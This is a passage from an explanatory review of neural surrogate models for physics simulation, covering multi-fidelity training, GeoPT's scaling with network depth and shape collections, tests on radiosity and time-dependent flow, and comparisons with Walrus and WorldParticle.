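A firm that runs its own solver can also produce some of its labelled simulations with less compute, by using coarser meshes or stopping the solver early. Setinek, Paischer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training*. If a coarse run takes a sixteenth as much compute as an accurate one, for example, the compute for 100 accurate runs is enough for 50 accurate and 800 coarse ones.

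The network receives the accuracy level of each example as an additional input, and after training it always receives the highest level. A single number λ controls the mixture, with the share of examples at each accuracy level ξ, scaled from 0 to 1, proportional to exp(λξ). For levels of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a λ of −2, the shares are 67, 24 and 9 percent. As the budget grows, the best mixture contains a larger share of accurate runs, and the benefit of mixing eventually disappears.

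In 20 experiments, the best mixture matched the accuracy of accurate simulations alone with 3.1 times less solver computing on average, and up to 6.3 times less. For flow around two-dimensional wing sections, it saved 1,820 core-hours, cutting simulation time on a 64-core processor from about two days to 19 hours. The tests did not include complex three-dimensional shapes or meshes as large as DrivAerML's.

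Setinek and colleagues also left out simplified physics, for which they saw little evidence of useful transfer. SimpFlow, published the following month, provides some such evidence. Its potential flow simulations helped in all 24 flow tests, even though their physics is incorrect and not just imprecise.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Needed in addition to accurate simulations of the task | Computing for the additional data | Reported saving |
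|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPT | 13,463 3D models | 6,000 core-hours | 20–60% fewer simulations |
| SimpFlow | 8,971 closed 3D models | About 44 thread-hours | 35–68% fewer simulations |
| Six pooled datasets | About 70,000 finished simulations | None if public, otherwise tens of millions of core-hours | 88–94% fewer simulations |
| SUVs to pickups | 1,981 finished simulations | None if the firm already has them | About 50% fewer simulations |
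| Mixed accuracy | A solver with adjustable accuracy | Included in the budget | 3.1 times less solver computing on average |

Much of the difference in compute between GeoPT and SimpFlow comes from the size of their datasets. For a dataset the size of SimpFlow's, generating GeoPT's labels would take about 120 thread-hours. The methods' savings are also measured against different baselines, ranging from 40 to 200 simulations, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

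For a firm designing cars or wings, pooled simulations seem the best starting point if the licences allow it, especially when the firm can run only a few new simulations. GeoPT and SimpFlow are more useful where 3D models exist but nobody has published suitable simulations. Mixing accuracy levels could be combined with any of the other methods, because it changes how a firm produces its labelled simulations and doesn't affect the network's starting weights. The savings might overlap, though, since the network could learn the same coarse features of the flow from pre-training and from low-accuracy simulations.

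## Larger models, more shapes and other kinds of physics

Almost all the GeoPT results so far come from the base model, which has 8 layers and 3 million parameters and was trained on cars, aircraft and boats. Wu and colleagues also tried deeper networks and larger collections of shapes. They write on their project page that GeoPT's ability to benefit from larger networks can be the basis for a physics foundation model.

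### Deeper networks

The team trained 8-, 16- and 32-layer versions of Transolver, with and without GeoPT's pre-training, on all the simulations for each task. The table gives the relative L2 error.

| Task | From scratch, 8 layers | From scratch, 16 | From scratch, 32 | GeoPT, 8 layers | GeoPT, 16 | GeoPT, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
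| NASA-CRM | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| AirCraft | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| DTCHull | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.146 | 0.144 | 0.141 |
| Car-Crash | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.166 |

Without pre-training, adding layers helped only up to a point. On AirCraft, going from 8 to 32 layers raised the error from 0.110 to 0.115, and on three other tasks the error was higher with 32 layers than with 16. With GeoPT, doubling the layers from 8 to 16, and again to 32, lowered the error on every task each time, though the second doubling made almost no difference on crashes.

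Wu and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. They think pre-training prevents this by restricting the solutions the network can reach. Their explanation is plausible with 15 million parameters and only 100 simulations, but the paper doesn't give the errors on the training simulations, which would show whether the larger networks had memorised them. The step size could also be the cause, because the published settings list the same one for all three network sizes, and deep networks that start from random weights often need smaller steps.

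Not all networks stop improving at this size. *Geometry Meets Physics* trained two others from scratch on DrivAerML. SMART kept improving from 11 to 79 million parameters, although the gains shrank, while Erwin tended to overfit as it grew from 2 to 30 million. Most published networks for irregular meshes have only 1 to 5 million parameters.

An engineer without a pre-trained network would choose whichever size works best. When GeoPT and the network without pre-training each use their best size, GeoPT's error is 18 percent lower on DrivAerML, 12 percent on the airliner, 24 percent on AirCraft, 14 percent on ships and 7 percent on crashes. With 8 layers, the advantage was larger on ships and crashes, at 20 and 10 percent. On crashes, doubling the layers without pre-training helped as much as pre-training the smaller network.

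For someone who already uses GeoPT, switching to the huge model improves accuracy with little extra compute. On DrivAerML, it lowered the error by 0.006 compared with the base model, and fine-tuning it takes about seven more GPU-hours. Going from 80 to 100 training cars lowered the base model's error by 0.009, but simulating the 20 extra cars takes 1.2 million core-hours.

But adding layers alone won't improve the method much. On DrivAerML, each doubling of the number of layers lowered GeoPT's error by about 4 percent on average. At that rate, halving the error would take 17 doublings, or a network with about a million layers.

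### More shapes

Wu and colleagues also pre-trained the huge model on three collections of different sizes. The smallest is the usual one, with roughly 10,000 cars, aircraft and boats. The next is all of ShapeNet, about 50,000 shapes that include furniture and mobile phones. The largest has about 300,000 shapes, including more than 250,000 that the team added from Hunyuan3D, the AI model whose shape features had mostly failed to help Transolver.

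Wu and colleagues report that the larger collections improved the results, even though most of the new shapes look nothing like vehicles. They published the results only as a graph, and they say the task that benefited most was AirCraft, whose smooth designs are rare in ShapeNet. If every run lasted 200 epochs, the run with 300,000 shapes also had about 22 times as many training steps as the usual one, so longer training may explain part of the improvement.

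Generating the data for so many shapes is still affordable. With 100 motions per shape and 16 core-seconds per motion, it takes

300,000 × 100 × 16 core-seconds ≈ 133,000 core-hours

which is about as much as two DrivAerML simulations. The files would take up about 110 terabytes, however, and 200 epochs of pre-training at the huge model's usual speed would take nearly 13,000 GPU-hours instead of 576.

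The two earlier experiments suggested that variety helps, one using single categories and the other using the corrected version of ShapeNet, but both changed the number of shapes as well as their type. For example, only one in seven shapes in the mixture is a boat, and the corrected version of ShapeNet has 29 percent fewer shapes than the first version.

AirCraft was the only task where a single category did slightly better. Wu and colleagues suggest that cars and boats are a distraction there because they are so unlike the AirCraft designs. But furniture and AI-generated objects in the larger collections apparently helped on the same task, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The size of the network may account for the difference, since a network with 15 million parameters has more room for unrelated shapes than one with 3 million.

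Chlon and Chlon, using static targets, found much less need for a large collection of shapes. They pre-trained one network on 61,822 shapes and another on 1,668, with the same number of training steps. On the simplified cars of WindsorML, both reached the target accuracy with 35 simulations. The next smaller number they tested was about half that, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Li and Xiao also got nearly the original savings on most tasks when they retrained GeoPT on 8,971 shapes. A few thousand shapes therefore seem to give most of the benefit on ordinary cars, but unusual designs may need many more.

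### Light around a toy rabbit

To test GeoPT on a different kind of physics, Wu and colleagues used radiosity, a classic method in computer graphics for calculating how light bounces between matt surfaces. It divides the surfaces into patches and solves

B_i = E_i + ρ_i Σ_j F_ij B_j

Here B_i is the light leaving patch i, E_i is the light it produces, and ρ_i is the share of incoming light it reflects. F_ij measures how much of the view from patch i patch j takes up, and is zero if something completely blocks the line between them. As with the source panels in SimpFlow, the value at each patch depends on the values at all the others.

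The scene is the Cornell box, a simple room that graphics researchers have used for tests since the 1980s. It contains the Stanford bunny, a well-known 3D model of a rabbit. The team computed 200 versions of the scene, varying the rabbit's position and size and the lights' strength, size and direction. It fine-tuned GeoPT on 160 of them, using the direction of the light as the velocity condition, and tested it on the other 40. The mean absolute error was 0.090, compared with 0.097 for a network trained from scratch.

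Before GeoPT was tested on light, the network had trained on 160 light simulations, all with the same rabbit. MIT News says its light simulations were accurate "despite never training on that 3D model or light physics beforehand", which is true only of the pre-training. The article also describes the light as passing through the rabbit, but radiosity models light bouncing off surfaces.

An improvement of 7 percent is modest, and Wu and colleagues don't report how much the error varies between training runs on this task. It is also surprisingly small, since light travels straight until it hits something, like GeoPT's particles, whereas air flows around obstacles. However, the particles never bounce, and in pre-training they move around the outside of a single object. In the Cornell box, the walls surround the space and reflect light back and forth.

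### Flows that change over time

Pre-training lowered the error by 13 percent on the time-dependent version of the ship task, where the network predicts the next moment's flow from the current one, and by 20 percent on the time-averaged version.

To simulate a whole voyage, a network would have to use each prediction as the input for the next, so its errors would build up. Wu and colleagues report the error for only a single step. They also don't compare it with the error from predicting that the flow stays the same, which can be a good prediction if the time step is short.

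*Geometry Meets Physics* shows how quickly errors can grow. For time-dependent tasks, it uses a separate kind of pre-training, in which the network reconstructs snapshots of simple physical processes, such as diffusion, that a fast solver generates during training. On a two-dimensional flow past an ellipse, the pre-trained network's error was 0.006 after one step and 0.033 after ten. Without pre-training, it was 0.008 and 0.044. Pre-training reduced the error by about a quarter at both points, but the error grew by about the same factor with or without it.

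### Turbulence without an object

Wu and colleagues have not tested GeoPT on flows without a solid object, such as turbulence in open air. They acknowledge that these flows depend mainly on how the fluid interacts with itself, and that earlier models pre-trained for them still rely on solver data, which takes a lot of computation to produce. They suggest that devoting part of the pre-training to empty space, where all the particles move freely, might help.

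Pre-training on random motion in empty space would probably not help much with turbulence. GeoPT's targets are arrows to the nearest surface, and empty space has no surfaces, so the team would need a new target. If the network had to predict each particle's later position instead, it could add the velocity to the starting position without looking at any other particle. Particles in free flight don't push on each other, so this task would leave out the interactions between neighbouring parts of a fluid that break large eddies into smaller ones in turbulence.

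### The goal of a physics foundation model

Minghao Guo told MIT News, "We believe physics is the third modality for AI models, after text and pixels." He and his colleagues describe GeoPT as a preview of a broader model of the physical world. They hope that training on more shapes and more complex phenomena will let it model weather, test materials and generate realistic videos. Weather depends largely on air interacting with air, which would make it especially difficult to model with the present method.

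Fei Sha, the Meta researcher who thinks the field is ready to build physics foundation models, points to GeoPT's success in a wide range of areas. Sha also credits it with challenging the belief that researchers must acquire "costly and specialized data". GeoPT reduces the need for such data but doesn't remove it. The range is also fairly narrow so far, since four of the five main tasks concern air or water flowing around a vehicle. Improvements were smallest on the other two kinds of physics, crashes and light, and Li and Xiao found no consistent benefit on crashes.

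Whether GeoPT could become a foundation model also depends on the definition. *Fluid Intelligence* (2025), by Neil Ashton, Johannes Brandstetter and Siddhartha Mishra, uses a strict one, under which a foundation model learns P(v, w), the probability of an input v, such as the shape, and an output w, such as the pressure, occurring together. It must learn this from a vast and varied collection of data. An ordinary neural simulator learns P(w|v), the probability of an output for a given input. In principle, a foundation model could also work backwards and propose shapes that would produce a desired pressure. GeoPT only learns to predict arrows or a physical field from shape and velocity, so it would not meet this definition at any size.

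The looser definition is a large pre-trained network that serves many tasks. GeoPT is adaptable enough to meet it but not large enough. Two other projects come closer in some respects.

| | GeoPT | Walrus | WorldParticle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 to 15 million | 1.3 billion | 157 million |
| Initial training data | Straight particle paths around 3D models | Simulations from 19 areas of physics | Simulations of one kind of material |
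| Prediction | A complete field, after fine-tuning | The next state of a fluid | The next position and velocity of each particle |
| Same initial weights for different kinds of physics | Yes | Yes | No |

### Walrus

Walrus, a model from the multi-institution collaboration Polymathic AI, has almost 90 times as many parameters as GeoPT's huge model. It was trained on simulations of fluids and similar systems. Most of the data comes from the Well, a 15-terabyte collection covering merging neutron stars, sound waves and layers of the Earth's atmosphere, according to the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words*. Solvers produced all of Walrus's training data, whereas GeoPT's 5 terabytes required calculating only straight lines and distances.

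Walrus predicts the next state of a system from several successive earlier states. *How Liquids and Gases Behave*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Walrus was pre-trained on about 8 million two-dimensional and 4 million three-dimensional examples. To keep errors from accumulating in the same places, Walrus shifts the input by a random amount before each step and shifts the prediction back afterwards. It had a lower error than three earlier models in 18 of 19 areas when predicting a single step, and was the most accurate in 12 over 20 to 60 steps.

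These results cover far more kinds of physics than GeoPT's, including flows without any solid object. But Walrus predicts how a flow develops from its earlier states, while a car designer starts with only a shape and a wind speed. *Geometry Meets Physics* lists Walrus among the models that typically don't support going directly from a shape to the finished flow. A general model would need both what Walrus learns about fluids and what GeoPT learns about shapes.

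### WorldParticle

Minghao Guo and Wojciech Matusik also worked on WorldParticle, which simulates fluids, sand, cloth, elastic objects and proteins as collections of particles. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *WorldParticle*, divide each time step into two parts. A simple formula first moves every particle as if only external forces, such as gravity, acted on it:

ṽ = v + Δt F/m

x̃ = x + ½ Δt (v + ṽ)

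where x and v are the particle's position and velocity, F is the external force, m the mass and Δt the length of the step. A transformer then predicts how contact with other particles and with obstacles changes the result. Take a grain of sand at rest on the floor and a step of 0.01 seconds. The formula gives it a downward speed of 9.8 centimetres per second and moves it half a millimetre into the floor. The network has to learn to put it back and stop it.

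GeoPT leaves out these interactions, in which particles push on one another. WorldParticle needs solver data from the start to learn them. Once trained, it can simulate hundreds of steps in a row, at 11 to 24 steps per second on one A100. It also handled obstacles and starting positions that were not in its training data. In one test, a tiger-shaped pile of sand collapsed plausibly, although the network had trained only on simple shapes such as boxes and cylinders.

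MIT publicised WorldParticle in November with an article by Zewe (2026), *A single AI model simulates the behavior of many substances*. Wang and colleagues trained six separate networks with the same design, one for each kind of material, rather than the single model described in the title. Zewe suggests that the system could show how sloshing oil affects an elastic valve, but none of the six categories combines a fluid with an elastic solid. Peter Yichen Chen, one of the lead researchers, wants "a GPT moment for simulation" and calls WorldParticle a first step towards a foundation model.

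WorldParticle is also limited to about 50,000 particles on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, because its first layer compares every particle with every other. A DrivAerML car has 160 million mesh points. Wang and colleagues propose more efficient forms of attention to raise the limit. They also want to train one network on all six categories, but expect it will be hard to keep that network as accurate as the separate ones.
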